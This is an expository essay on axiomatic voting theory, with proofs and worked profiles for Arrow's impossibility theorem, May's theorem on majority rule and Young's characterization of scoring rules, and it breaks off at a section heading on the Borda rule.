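# Axiomatic Characterizations of Voting Rules: The Positive Counterpart of Arrow's Theorem, and Whether Agent Theory Can Have One

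## Arrow's theorem and what a characterization theorem proves

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision, with voting as the central case. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern form around 1950, when he proposed a few conditions that a reasonable method of collective choice might have to meet and proved that no method meets them all. Researchers call such conditions axioms, although Arrow regarded his as value judgments. Later authors also used axioms to prove positive results called characterization theorems, which show that exactly one voting rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a given list of axioms. The theory of idealized agents, which asks how a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose, has impossibility theorems too, which raises the question of whether characterizations could also map its tradeoffs.

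### Profiles, rules and two examples

Suppose each voter ranks all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties. A profile is the full list of these rankings. A voting rule, or winner rule, is a function from profiles to non-empty sets of winning alternatives; if the set contains several alternatives, they tie. A ranking rule is a function from profiles to non-empty sets of strict rankings. Arrow instead used a social welfare function, which maps each profile to a single ordering in which alternatives may tie. We write abc for the ranking with a first, b second and c third. An ordering that puts a first and ties b with c for second place corresponds to two strict rankings, abc and acb.

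Plurality elects the alternative that the most voters rank first. The Borda rule, which the French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, uses the whole ballot. With m alternatives, each voter gives m − 1 points to the top one, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero. Both are scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each position and elect the alternative with the highest total. Pairwise majority compares the alternatives two at a time and places x above y if more voters prefer x to y than y to x. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. An alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and opponent. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one.

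Endriss (2021), in *Voting Rules and Characterisation Results*, uses a seven-voter profile to contrast scoring rules with the Condorcet winner. The table shows this profile beside a nine-voter profile in which the majority preferences form a cycle.

| | Seven-voter profile | Nine-voter cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 3 abc, 2 bca, 1 bac, 1 cab | 4 abc, 2 bca, 3 cab |
| a against b | 4 to 3 | 7 to 2 |
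| b against c | 6 to 1 | 6 to 3 |
| a against c | 4 to 3 | 4 to 5 |
| Plurality scores of a, b, c | 3, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Borda scores of a, b, c | 8, 9, 4 | 11, 8, 8 |

In the seven-voter profile, a is the Condorcet winner, but Borda elects b. An alternative's Borda score is the sum of its pairwise counts, which is 4 + 4 = 8 for a and 3 + 6 = 9 for b. Alternative b loses narrowly to a but beats c heavily, and Borda scores depend on the size of each victory, while pairwise majority depends only on who won. If first, second and third place are worth s₁, s₂ and s₃ points, a receives 3s₁ + 2s₂ + 2s₃ and b receives 3s₁ + 3s₂ + s₃, so b leads by s₂ − s₃. As Endriss points out, b therefore wins whenever each place is worth more than the next. Under plurality, a and b tie because second and third place are both worth nothing.

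The nine-voter cycle has no Condorcet winner. The margins are 5 for a over b, 3 for b over c and 1 for c over a, so whichever alternative a rule elects, a majority prefers some other one. Plurality and Borda both elect a, although five of the nine voters prefer c to a.

### Condorcet's paradox

Majority preference can form a cycle with only three voters. Suppose one ranks the options abc, one bca and one cab. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but every option loses to another by majority vote. Condorcet described this in 1785.

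No rule that satisfies two elementary fairness axioms, anonymity and neutrality, can pick a single winner from these three ballots. Anonymity requires that exchanging the voters' names does not change the outcome, and neutrality requires that renaming the alternatives renames the outcome in the same way. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives the same three ballots, cast by different voters. Anonymity then requires the outcome to stay the same, while neutrality requires it to rotate with the names, so a winner rule can only return a three-way tie. This is why the definition of a voting rule has to allow ties.

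### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's paradox is a defect of one method, pairwise majority. Arrow asked whether every method has some such defect. His conditions, in the form that has become standard and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the social welfare function has a value for every profile that the voters could possibly produce.
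- A complete and transitive result: the function compares any two alternatives, and if it places x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, it places x at least as high as z.
- Pareto: if every voter ranks x above y, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how voters rank x against y. If two profiles agree on that pair, voter by voter, the results agree on it too.
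- No dictator: there is no voter whose preference for one alternative over another always prevails, whatever the other voters prefer.

Arrow's theorem is that, with three or more alternatives, no social welfare function satisfies all five conditions. Arrow first published the result in 1950, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, with two other conditions in place of Pareto. One was that raising an alternative in the voters' rankings never harms it, and the other was that no collective preference is fixed regardless of what people want. In the proof, he derived Pareto from these two conditions and IIA.

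IIA is the least familiar condition on the list, and both Borda and plurality fail it. In the seven-voter profile, Borda places b above a by 9 points to 8. If the two voters with bca move c to the bottom, their ballots become bac. No voter has changed how they rank a against b, but a now leads by 10 points to 9. Under plurality, a and b tie 3 to 3 in the original profile. If the single voter with cab moves c to last place, a leads 4 to 3.

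Arrow defended IIA with the case of a candidate who dies after the ballots are in. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. In a points election he constructed, x beats y, z and w outright but only ties with z once y is removed, even though every voter prefers x to y. The case does not quite fit IIA, because a death shortens the list of candidates and leaves everyone's preferences unchanged, whereas IIA compares two sets of preferences over the same list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars still disagree about whether Arrow confused two different principles. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects more directly that, in the American presidential election of 2000, IIA would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to the comparison of Al Gore with George W. Bush, although Nader was on the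 ballot and in any ordinary sense relevant.

A stronger argument for IIA comes from strategic voting. If two of the three voters with abc in the seven-voter profile insincerely report acb, the Borda scores become 8 for a, 7 for b and 6 for c. These voters get their favourite, a, elected by ranking its rival b last. Borda reportedly replied to such complaints that he had intended his scheme for honest people.

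The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) gives a full proof of the theorem, which finds smaller and smaller decisive groups of voters. A group is decisive if, for every pair of alternatives, the result places x above y whenever all members of the group do. By Pareto, the group of all voters is decisive. If a group prevails on even one pair, x over y, when everybody else has the opposite preference, then it is decisive on every pair. To show this, suppose its members rank v, x, y, w in that order, and all the others put v above x, y above w, and y above x. The result has x above y by assumption, and v above x and y above w by Pareto, so it has v above w by transitivity. The others may rank v and w either way, so by IIA the result has v above w in every profile where all the group's members do. (The cases where some of the four alternatives coincide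 are similar.) Now suppose a decisive group of two or more voters is split into two parts. One part ranks abc, the other bca, and everybody outside the group cab, which is Condorcet's pattern again. The result places b above c, because the whole group does. If it also places a above c, the abc voters have prevailed alone on that pair. If it does not, b must stand above a, and the bca voters have prevailed alone on that pair. Either way, one of the parts is decisive. Repeated splitting eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

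Any method that satisfies four of Arrow's conditions must violate the fifth, but the violation may be limited to some profile where the result isn't an ordering, or some pair of profiles where IIA fails. The method can still work well in most elections. Pairwise majority, for example, gives the ordering abc for the seven-voter profile.

### From impossibility to characterization

Arrow's proof shows that, apart from non-dictatorship, the other four conditions are satisfied only by dictatorships. Conversely, when ballots contain no ties, copying one voter's ranking satisfies all four. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, accordingly describes Arrow's theorem as the first characterization result in social choice theory. With n voters and no ties, exactly n social welfare functions satisfy the four conditions, one for each possible dictator.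 Non-dictatorship excludes all n, so no function satisfies all five conditions.

The same relation holds for any axioms. Given a list S, write M(S) for the set of rules that satisfy everything on it. An impossibility theorem is a proof that M(S) is empty. A characterization theorem is a proof that M(S) consists of one particular rule, or of the members of one particular family. Such a proof has two halves: one checks that the rule satisfies the axioms, which is often routine, and then shows that nothing else does, which is usually the hard part. Adding a further axiom t to the list gives

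M(S ∪ {t}) = M(S) ∩ M({t}).

If M(S) contains a single rule and that rule fails t, then no rule satisfies both S and t. Each axiom that this rule fails therefore gives an impossibility theorem without further proof. If M(S) contains several rules, S and t are incompatible only if every one of them fails t. Otherwise, S and t together characterize the smaller set of rules in M(S) that satisfy t.

In the seven-voter profile, every scoring rule that never gives a lower place more points than a higher one gives b at least as many points as the Condorcet winner, a. None of these rules elects a alone, so none is Condorcet-consistent. Adding Condorcet-consistency to any list of axioms that characterizes this family therefore makes the list impossible to satisfy. Such lists exist, and they typically include reinforcement, an axiom about merging two electorates that was the basis of H. Peyton Young's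 1970s theorem on scoring rules. Axioms can be combined in this way only if they apply to the same kind of function. Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed set of voters, while reinforcement is meaningful only when the size of the electorate can vary.

Removing an axiom from S can enlarge M(S) but never shrink it. An axiom is independent of the others if some rule satisfies all the others but fails it. If no such rule exists, the axiom follows from the rest, and dropping it admits no new rules. Papers that prove characterization theorems therefore usually include, for each axiom, a rule that fails only that one. These examples show what relaxing the axiom would allow.

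Arrow's five conditions all pass this test. Dictatorship fails only non-dictatorship. The function that always declares all alternatives tied fails only Pareto, and the Borda ranking fails only IIA. Pairwise majority fails only the requirement that the result be transitive.

The theorem also needs the unrestricted domain condition. Suppose the alternatives lie on a line, such as the political spectrum from left to right, and each voter has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and all their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, pairwise majority always produces an ordering, with the median voter's favourite at the top. On such a domain, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's other conditions, provided the profiles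 vary enough that no single voter is the median in all of them. In 1950 Arrow thought the unrestricted domain was the condition to relax. Single-peakedness is sufficient for a majority ordering but not necessary. In the seven-voter profile, the majorities form an ordering even though each of the three alternatives is last on somebody's ballot, which cannot happen to the middle alternative when preferences are single-peaked.

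A single example can show that relaxing Arrow's conditions admits some rule, but determining whether it admits a good one requires characterizing all the rules that satisfy the relaxed conditions. Allan Gibbard did this in 1969 for a modest relaxation that still requires collective preference to be transitive but not collective indifference. He proved that the only rules it admits are oligarchies, in which the members of some group jointly impose any preference they all share, and each member can veto any collective preference contrary to their own. If the rule must also be anonymous, every voter belongs to this group, so society can prefer one alternative to another only by unanimity. In the seven-voter profile, the voters are not unanimous about any pair, so all three alternatives tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this relaxation is not a promising way to avoid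 Arrow's impossibility result, which seems right.

Young complained in 1975, in a passage that Merlin quotes, that Arrow's result "leaves open the problem of defining what can be done". The problem is clearest with two alternatives, where no cycle can arise, IIA holds trivially, and majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. Many other rules meet them too, such as one that declares a tie unless two thirds of the voters agree. Arrow's conditions give no reason to choose one of these rules over another. Kenneth May's 1952 theorem replaces them with axioms that only majority rule satisfies.

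## 1952: May's theorem on majority rule

The American mathematician Kenneth May published his theorem in *Econometrica* in 1952. He proved that when a group chooses between two alternatives, x and y, majority rule is the only method that satisfies four conditions. Endriss (2017) observes in *Computational Social Choice* that conditions such as anonymity are easier to argue for than majority rule itself, and that this has made the theorem popular well beyond mathematics. Goodin and List (2006), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, trace it through decades of democratic theory, including the work of Robert Dahl, who used it as one of his four justifications for majority rule.

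### The model and the four conditions

Each of n voters reports 1 if they prefer x, −1 if they prefer y, and 0 if they are indifferent or abstain. A rule f turns the list of reports D₁, …, Dₙ into a group decision D, which is also 1, 0 or −1, with 0 for a tie. Write N(1), N(0) and N(−1) for the number of voters who give each report. Majority rule sets D = 1 if N(1) is larger than N(−1), D = −1 if it is smaller, and D = 0 if the two are equal. Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, lecture slides that take their title from May's paper, states the four conditions in this notation:

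- Decisiveness: f has exactly one value for every possible list of reports.
- Anonymity: D stays the same when voters exchange their reports.
- Neutrality: f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ). If every voter reverses their preference, the group decision reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if D is 0 or 1, and one voter raises their report while nobody else changes theirs, the new decision is 1.

Decisiveness permits ties, since 0 is an allowed value. Positive responsiveness requires that extra support never harm an alternative and that it break any tie in that alternative's favour. A rule that declares a tie unless two thirds of the voters agree meets only the first requirement. Under this rule, a two-to-three split among five voters is a tie, and it remains a tie if one of the three changes sides.

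### The proof

Majority rule plainly satisfies all four conditions. To show that nothing else does, let f be any rule that satisfies them.

1. Two lists with the same three counts differ only in which voter gave which report. By anonymity, D therefore depends only on N(1), N(0) and N(−1).
2. Suppose N(1) = N(−1). If every voter reverses their report, the counts do not change, so D stays the same. By neutrality, however, D becomes −D. Decisiveness allows only one value, so D = −D, which means that D = 0.
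3. Suppose N(1) exceeds N(−1) by one. Change one of the reports of 1 to 0. The two sides are now equal, so D = 0 by step 2. When the voter returns to 1, positive responsiveness gives D = 1. If the lead is two, the same change reduces it to one, where D is already known to be 1, and D remains 1 when the voter returns. The argument continues in this way for every larger lead.
4. Suppose N(1) is smaller than N(−1). Reversing every report gives the case in step 3, where D = 1, so by neutrality the original decision is −1.

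For example, suppose five voters report 1, 1, −1, 0 and 0. If the second voter abstains, the reports are 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0. Reversing them gives −1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which are the same reports from different voters, so the decision must be a tie. If the second voter then switches back to 1, x must win. Two votes out of five are enough here because May's conditions include no quorum.

When the number of voters is odd, nobody abstains, and the rule always names a single winner, a weaker condition can replace positive responsiveness. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses the condition that extra support never turns a winner into a loser. Suppose y won with two votes to x's three. If one of x's supporters switched to y, y would still have to win, now by three votes to two. But this is the original vote with the names exchanged, so by neutrality x would have to win, a contradiction.

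### Dropping one condition at a time

Hansen gives four rules, each of which fails exactly one of May's conditions. The table applies them to the five reports above, assuming the first voter has the double vote.

| Rule | Condition it fails | Result for 1, 1, −1, 0, 0 | What an institution gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, but the group adopts both alternatives if the sides are equal | Decisiveness | x | No deadlock, if the two alternatives are compatible |
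| Majority rule with a double vote for one voter | Anonymity | x, by 3 to 1 | More weight for expertise or for a larger stake |
| x wins with more than twice as many votes as y, ties with exactly twice as many, and otherwise loses | Neutrality | Tie | Protection for y, for example as the status quo |
| An alternative wins only if every voter supports it | Positive responsiveness | Tie | No decision against any voter's wishes |

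These examples show that none of the four conditions follows from the other three. In 1953 May published a note on their complete independence, a stronger property that requires every combination of satisfied and violated conditions to be possible.

Some of these violations are deliberate. Goodin and List accept that expert panels may have reasons to treat voters unequally, and juries and some referendums to treat the options unequally. The unanimity rule is formally neutral, but if a tie means in practice that nothing changes, the rule protects the status quo even more strongly than a two-thirds requirement does.

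When a rule must always name a single winner and no one abstains, dropping neutrality leaves the quota rules, under which x wins if it has at least q votes. By anonymity, only the number of x's supporters matters, and if x wins with k supporters it must also win with k + 1. With five voters, q can be anything from 0, where x always wins, to 6, where it never does. Since y wins if it has at least 6 − q votes, neutrality requires q = 6 − q, so q = 3. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* derives May's theorem for odd electorates from a theorem on quota rules in a similar way, and Merlin credits Peter Fishburn with characterizing the related family of qualified majorities in 1973. With six voters, neutrality would require q = 3½, so no quota rule is neutral.

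### Ties

If six voters split three to three, majority rule produces a tie, and an institution that has to act must break it somehow. Giving the chair a casting vote violates anonymity, and keeping the status quo violates neutrality. A coin toss treats everyone alike, but then the ballots no longer determine the winner. Any rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and decisiveness must produce a tie here, because step 2 of May's proof uses only those three conditions.

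Hervé Moulin studied the general problem in 1983, for n voters who rank m alternatives without ties. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) reports his result that an anonymous and neutral rule can always name a single winner if and only if gcd(n, m!) = 1, meaning that no whole number from 2 to m divides n. With two alternatives n must be odd, and with three it must be divisible by neither 2 nor 3.

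The "only if" part also needs Pareto. Suppose a prime p, no larger than m, divides n. Put the same p alternatives at the top of every ballot, and let n/p voters submit each of the p rotations of a fixed order of them. As with Condorcet's three ballots, none of these alternatives can win alone, and Pareto excludes everything below them. Without Pareto, a rule can sometimes still name a single winner. If two voters submit abc and bac, then a and b are interchangeable, so neither can win alone, but the rule can elect c, which both voters rank last.

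Institutions rarely control exactly how many people vote, so a more practical aim is to avoid ties wherever anonymity and neutrality allow it. *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2024) reports a proof by Xia that some rules achieve this on every profile where any rule can. These rules therefore maximize the chance of a single winner that respects both conditions, whatever the probabilities of the profiles. When ballots are strict rankings, a computer can apply one such rule in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

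Feys treats tie-breaking in sports tournaments and elections together. The input consists of provisional standings, which may contain ties, and further data such as match results or ballots. A symmetry of the input is a renaming of the competitors that leaves the standings and the data unchanged. Feys first proves that a rule that always produces a strict ranking cannot be neutral if any input has a symmetry that turns one competitor into another. Neutrality would require the symmetry to leave the final ranking unchanged, but such a renaming always changes a strict ranking. Feys calls this condition anonymity, because the competitors in a tournament are the players, but in an election they correspond to the alternatives.

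When ties are allowed, Feys characterizes the rule that puts two competitors in the same group exactly when some symmetry turns one into the other. It is the only rule that satisfies two axioms, which roughly require interchangeable competitors to stay together and the groups to be otherwise as small as possible. Feys then shows that any strict rule that respects these groups consists of the groups plus an arbitrary order of tied groups and of the competitors within each group. In a three-to-three vote, x and y form one group, and the chair or the status quo supplies the arbitrary order.

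Feys presents the impossibility as unconditional, unlike Moulin's, but the difference comes largely from the choice of inputs. His voting example allows any number of voters, including zero, and an empty set of ballots is symmetrical. If exactly five voters submit strict rankings of three alternatives, no profile has a symmetry that exchanges alternatives, and the impossibility does not arise.

### Equality without anonymity

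May remarked that anonymity was more usually called equality. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) argues that the two are different. Suppose nine voters are divided into three counties, with voters 1 to 3 in the first, 4 to 6 in the second and 7 to 9 in the third. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the three representatives then decide by majority. If voters 1 to 5 support A and voters 6 to 9 support B, A wins the first two counties and therefore the election. If voters 5 and 9 exchange ballots, B wins the second and third counties and therefore the election. The rule is not anonymous, because the exchange changes the result, but no voter has a privileged position.

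Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule equitable if, for any two voters v and w, some rearrangement of the electorate puts v in w's place and leaves the outcome unchanged for every possible set of ballots. Anonymity requires that every rearrangement leave the outcome unchanged. The county system is equitable because swapping two whole counties, or two voters in the same county, never changes the outcome. A dictatorship is not equitable, because putting another voter in the dictator's place changes the outcome for some ballots.

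Equitable rules can give small groups a lot of power. A winning coalition is a group whose members decide the outcome whenever they agree. Under majority rule it must contain at least half the voters, but in the county system four of the nine are enough, two in each of two counties. With many large counties, the necessary share falls towards a quarter. Another equitable rule arranges the voters in a square grid. If all the members of some row and some column agree, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority decides. With 100 voters, a row and a column together contain only 19 people.

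For every n, Bartholdi and colleagues construct an equitable, neutral and positively responsive rule with winning coalitions of about 2√n voters. They also prove that no equitable rule has winning coalitions smaller than √n. The proof of this lower bound is easiest to see when the voters sit in a circle and rotating them never changes the outcome. Let S be a winning coalition with s members. Shifting S by k places round the circle gives another winning coalition. The two must overlap, since otherwise they could vote for opposite sides and both win. For each of the n possible values of k, S must therefore contain a pair of members k places apart. S has only s² ordered pairs, so s² is at least n. In an electorate of 140 million, this minimum is nearly 12,000 voters.

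A stronger requirement extends the symmetry from individuals to pairs. For any two ordered pairs of voters, some rearrangement that never changes the outcome must move one pair into the places of the other. The county system fails this requirement because voters 1 and 2 share a county and voters 1 and 4 do not. For almost all n, majority rule is the only neutral and positively responsive rule that meets it. If the requirement covers ordered groups of six instead of pairs, the result holds for every n, although its proof relies on the classification of finite simple groups. May's conclusion therefore requires more than equality between individuals but less than full anonymity. Bartholdi and colleagues also cite a 1960 result by John Isbell that, when preferences are strict, an equitable and neutral rule can avoid ties for some even numbers of voters but not for others.

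### Why the theorem does not extend pair by pair

May thought that his theorem also covered choices among three or more alternatives, since one could build the group's choices from its preferences on each pair. Hansen quotes an objection from the 1963 edition of Arrow's book that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive. In the nine-voter cycle, the three pairwise majorities do not determine which alternative should win.

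A sequence of pairwise votes produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda can make any of the three alternatives win. If a faces b first, a wins and then loses to c. If b faces c first, b wins and then loses to a. If a faces c first, c wins and then loses to b.

Arrow added that plurality and the Borda rule both satisfy May's conditions when there are more than two alternatives, so the conditions no longer select a single rule. Whether plurality satisfies them depends on the type of ballot. In the seven-voter profile (3 abc, 2 bca, 1 bac, 1 cab), a and b tie with three first places each. If the two voters with bca raise a to second place, a gains no first places and the tie remains. Plurality on ranked ballots therefore fails the version of positive responsiveness that Endriss uses, in which a tied winner must win alone once any voter raises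 it. Stronger results for ranked ballots need further axioms, such as those that *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) uses to characterize the Minimax rule.

### Plurality ballots

If voters can name only one alternative, plurality does satisfy May's conditions, and Goodin and List proved that no other rule does. By anonymity, only the vote totals matter. Suppose an alternative j is among the winners with fewer votes than another alternative h. If j and h exchange totals, h is among the winners by neutrality. But moving votes from h to j produces the same totals, and by positive responsiveness this makes j the only winner, a contradiction. Only alternatives with the highest total can therefore win. If several share the highest total, exchanging their names leaves the totals unchanged, so by neutrality they all tie.

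Goodin and List call this a conditional defence of plurality, because it takes the ballot as given. They discuss an example of Fishburn's in which 34 voters rank the candidates xyz, 33 rank them yzx and 33 rank them zyx. Plurality elects x, although the other 66 voters rank it last. A majority prefers y to each of the others, but ballots that name one candidate record only 34 votes for x and 33 each for y and z. Given these totals, May's conditions require x to win.

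Goodin and List attribute the bad result to the ballot. They argue that it is often easier to change how a few hundred officials count votes than how millions of people cast them. Their argument seems a fair defence of plurality where the ballot is fixed, but it gives no reason to keep such a ballot.

If voters may approve of several alternatives, approval voting counts every approval as one point and satisfies all the conditions. So does a rule that divides one point equally among the alternatives a voter approves. To exclude the second rule, Goodin and List strengthen anonymity by requiring the outcome to stay the same even when voters swap their verdicts on one alternative and keep their verdicts on the others. Approval voting is then the only rule that satisfies the conditions.

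### Where majority rule works

Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On The Robustness of Majority Rule*, take a different approach to choices among more than two alternatives. They keep full rankings and pairwise majority, and ask on which preference domains the method works. A preference domain is a set of rankings that voters might have, such as the single-peaked rankings along one line. A rule works on a domain if it satisfies five axioms there: Pareto, anonymity, neutrality, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and generic decisiveness, which requires a single winner except in rare, exactly balanced profiles. Unlike Arrow's IIA, their independence axiom requires a winner to keep winning when losing alternatives are removed from the ballot.

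Dasgupta and Maskin show that majority rule works on a larger class of domains than essentially any other rule. In a 1998 draft, they stated part of the argument in terms of transitivity: in a large population, if some anonymous and neutral rule that satisfies Pareto gives transitive results on a domain, majority rule does too.

Another rule can fail where majority rule works. Suppose every voter has either abc or bca. The majority ranking is that of the larger group, so no cycle can arise. With three voters of the first kind and two of the second, the Borda scores are 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for c. Borda elects b, but if c leaves the ballot, a wins by three votes to two. Borda therefore fails the independence axiom on this domain.

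The comparison concerns which domains are safe for each rule and does not estimate how often real voters' preferences belong to one. *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin 2020) adds the requirement that no coalition of voters can gain by misreporting its preferences. With this addition, on any domain where some rule satisfies all the axioms, majority rule is the only one that does. The result still holds if the requirement applies only to arbitrarily small coalitions. No rule satisfies all these axioms on the unrestricted domain, so a characterization that covers every profile must drop at least one of them.

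## 1973 to 1975: Young's theorem on scoring rules

Arrow and May both assumed a fixed group of voters. In the early 1970s John H. Smith and H. Peyton Young let the electorate vary, and asked how the outcomes of two separate elections should relate to the outcome of a joint one. Their work produced a positive theorem comparable to May's for choices among three or more alternatives. Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for a method to be a "point system". Young (1974), in *A Note on Preference Aggregation*, proved a similar result with an argument that Merlin considers shorter and clearer. Both results concern Arrow's social welfare functions, which rank all the alternatives. Young's version for rules that select winners appeared in 1975, although he wrote it first.

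### Merging two electorates

Let F(x) be the set of winners for profile x, and let x + y be the profile that results when two separate electorates with profiles x and y vote together. Reinforcement requires that

if F(x) and F(y) have a member in common, then F(x + y) = F(x) ∩ F(y).

Suppose a and b tie for first in the north of a country, while a and c tie for first in the south. The whole country must then elect a alone, because a won in both parts and b and c each won in only one. Young called this condition consistency and Smith called it separability.

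Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because an alternative's total score is the sum of its scores in the two electorates. An alternative with the highest score in both electorates has the highest total, and any alternative that matches this total must also have the highest score in both. Runoff systems, which Smith also studied but did not characterize, can violate reinforcement. In the example below, the two alternatives with the most first places advance to a second round.

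| | First electorate | Second electorate | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 4 abc, 3 bac, 4 cba | 3 abc, 2 bac | 7 abc, 5 bac, 4 cba |
| First places of a, b, c | 4, 3, 4 | 3, 2, 0 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Second round | a beats c, 7 to 4 | a beats b, 3 to 2 | b beats a, 9 to 7 |

Alternative a wins in each electorate but loses when they merge. In the first electorate, b would have beaten a by 7 to 4 but missed the second round by one vote.

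Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2018), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*, argue that rejecting reinforcement would mean treating large and small societies differently. The economist Roger Myerson gives a strategic argument in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* (1995). Suppose a bloc of voters is choosing between two ways of voting. If switching from one to the other can change the winner from a to b in some circumstances, Myerson requires that the same switch never change it from b to a in others. Otherwise voters who care only about a and b may not know which way to vote. Reinforcement implies this condition, and the condition implies reinforcement if all the alternatives tie when nobody votes. In the runoff example, suppose the eleven voters of the first electorate are deciding whether to vote at all. If nobody else votes, their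 ballots turn a tie among all the alternatives into a win for a. If the other five have voted, the same ballots change the winner from a to b.

These arguments have some force, but two electorates can agree on a winner for different reasons. In the first electorate above, a won because its strongest rival had been eliminated, and it isn't obvious that such a win should count towards a joint decision.

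Continuity concerns a large group that merges with a small one. It requires that for any profiles x and y,

F(nx + y) is contained in F(x) once n is large enough,

where nx stands for n copies of x. A sufficiently large group can therefore always prevail over a fixed one, although the small group may still break a tie within the large one. Myerson calls this the overwhelming-majority axiom. A rule that elects the alternative with the most first places and breaks ties by counting second places violates it. If one voter has abc and another bca, a and b have one first place each, and b wins because it also has a second place. A thousand copies of this pair also elect b. If one more voter arrives with acb, a has 1,001 first places to b's 1,000 and wins, and no number of copies would prevent this.

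### The theorem

A simple scoring rule uses one list of points, s₁ for first place, s₂ for second and so on, and uses the same list for every number of voters. A composite scoring rule uses a second list to break ties under the first, perhaps a third to break those that remain, and so on. Young's 1975 theorem has two parts:

- A winner rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement if and only if it is a simple or composite scoring rule.
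- It also satisfies continuity if and only if it is a simple scoring rule.

Requiring continuity makes little difference in practice. In an electorate of at most n voters, the rule that compares first places and breaks ties by second places gives the same results as a simple rule worth 1, 1/(n + 1) and 0 points, because n second places cannot outweigh one first place. The two rules differ only because the theorem allows electorates of any size.

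The points need not decrease from first place to last. The theorem therefore also covers the rule that elects the alternative with the most last places, and the trivial rule, which gives every place the same points and so always ties all the alternatives. Skowron and colleagues point out that a further axiom, such as Pareto, is needed to obtain the usual definition, in which a higher place is worth at least as much as a lower one.

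Reinforcement and neutrality are often easy to check, so the theorem is also a useful tool. *Optimal Voting* (2026) examines which rule produces the highest expected welfare when voters' utilities are random and the rule can use only their rankings. For each welfare measure it studies, an alternative's expected welfare depends on a sum with one term per voter. Young's axioms therefore hold, and some scoring rule is optimal on average as the electorate grows.

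### The proof for three alternatives

Scoring rules satisfy the axioms because scores are added. The proof of the converse represents the rule as a geometric object. The argument below combines Young's method, as Merlin presents it, with some steps from Myerson's proof. It assumes all four axioms and that the rule is not the trivial one.

1. By anonymity, only the number of voters with each ranking matters. In the order abc, acb, bac, bca, cab, cba, the seven-voter profile (3 abc, 2 bca, 1 bac, 1 cab) becomes the vector (3, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0).
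2. If there is exactly one voter for each of the six rankings, all the alternatives tie by neutrality. By reinforcement, adding these six voters to any profile leaves its winners unchanged. A vector with negative entries can therefore have the winners that result when enough such groups of six make all its entries positive. Reinforcement also gives k copies of a profile the same winners as one copy, so x/k can have the winners of x. The rule now has a value at every point with fractional coordinates in a six-dimensional space.
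3. Let A be the set of points where a wins alone and B the set where b does. If x and y are in A, so is x + y by reinforcement, and so is every weighted average of x and y with fractional weights. A is therefore convex, as is B, and the two don't overlap. They are not empty either. If a and b tie somewhere, then after renaming b as c, a and c tie at another point, and the sum of the two points elects a alone.
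4. Two convex sets that do not overlap lie on opposite sides of some hyperplane. In this case, there are six coefficients, one for each ranking, such that the weighted sum of the voter counts is never negative in A and never positive in B. Each coefficient measures how much one ballot helps a against b. (Young needed two lemmas here, because points with fractional coordinates leave gaps in the space.) Exchanging the names a and b exchanges A and B, so the coefficients can be chosen to change sign under this exchange. They are then p for abc and −p for bac, q for acb and −q for bca, and r for cab and −r for cba.
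5. If a is among the winners at x, adding any number of copies of x to a point in A gives another point in A. The weighted sum at x therefore can't be negative. If b is among the winners too, it can't be positive either, so it is zero. On Condorcet's three ballots, abc, bca and cab, all the alternatives tie, so p − q + r = 0. Now set s₁ = q, s₂ = r and s₃ = 0. Since q = p + r, it follows that p = s₁ − s₂, q = s₁ − s₃ and r = s₂ − s₃. Each coefficient is the number of points that a gains from the ballot minus the number that b gains, and the weighted sum is a's score minus b's. By neutrality, the same points work for every pair.
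6. By step 5, no winner has a lower score than any other alternative. Conversely, suppose that no alternative has a higher score than a at x. Add many copies of x to a point in A where a's score is strictly the highest. Alternative a then has strictly the highest score in the sum and wins alone. By continuity, the winners of this sum are among the winners at x, so a wins at x.

Without continuity, step 6 can fail when a and b have equal scores, and one of them may win alone. Applying the same argument where the scores are equal then yields a second list of points for breaking ties. Each repetition lowers the dimension, so with m alternatives a rule needs at most m − 1 lists.

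With more than three alternatives, the ballots in step 5 might elect a fourth alternative instead of a, b and c. Myerson prevents this by first adding many copies of a profile in which exactly these three tie. Young's version for social welfare functions avoids this problem because a complete ordering compares a with b even when neither wins.

### From the family to the Borda rule

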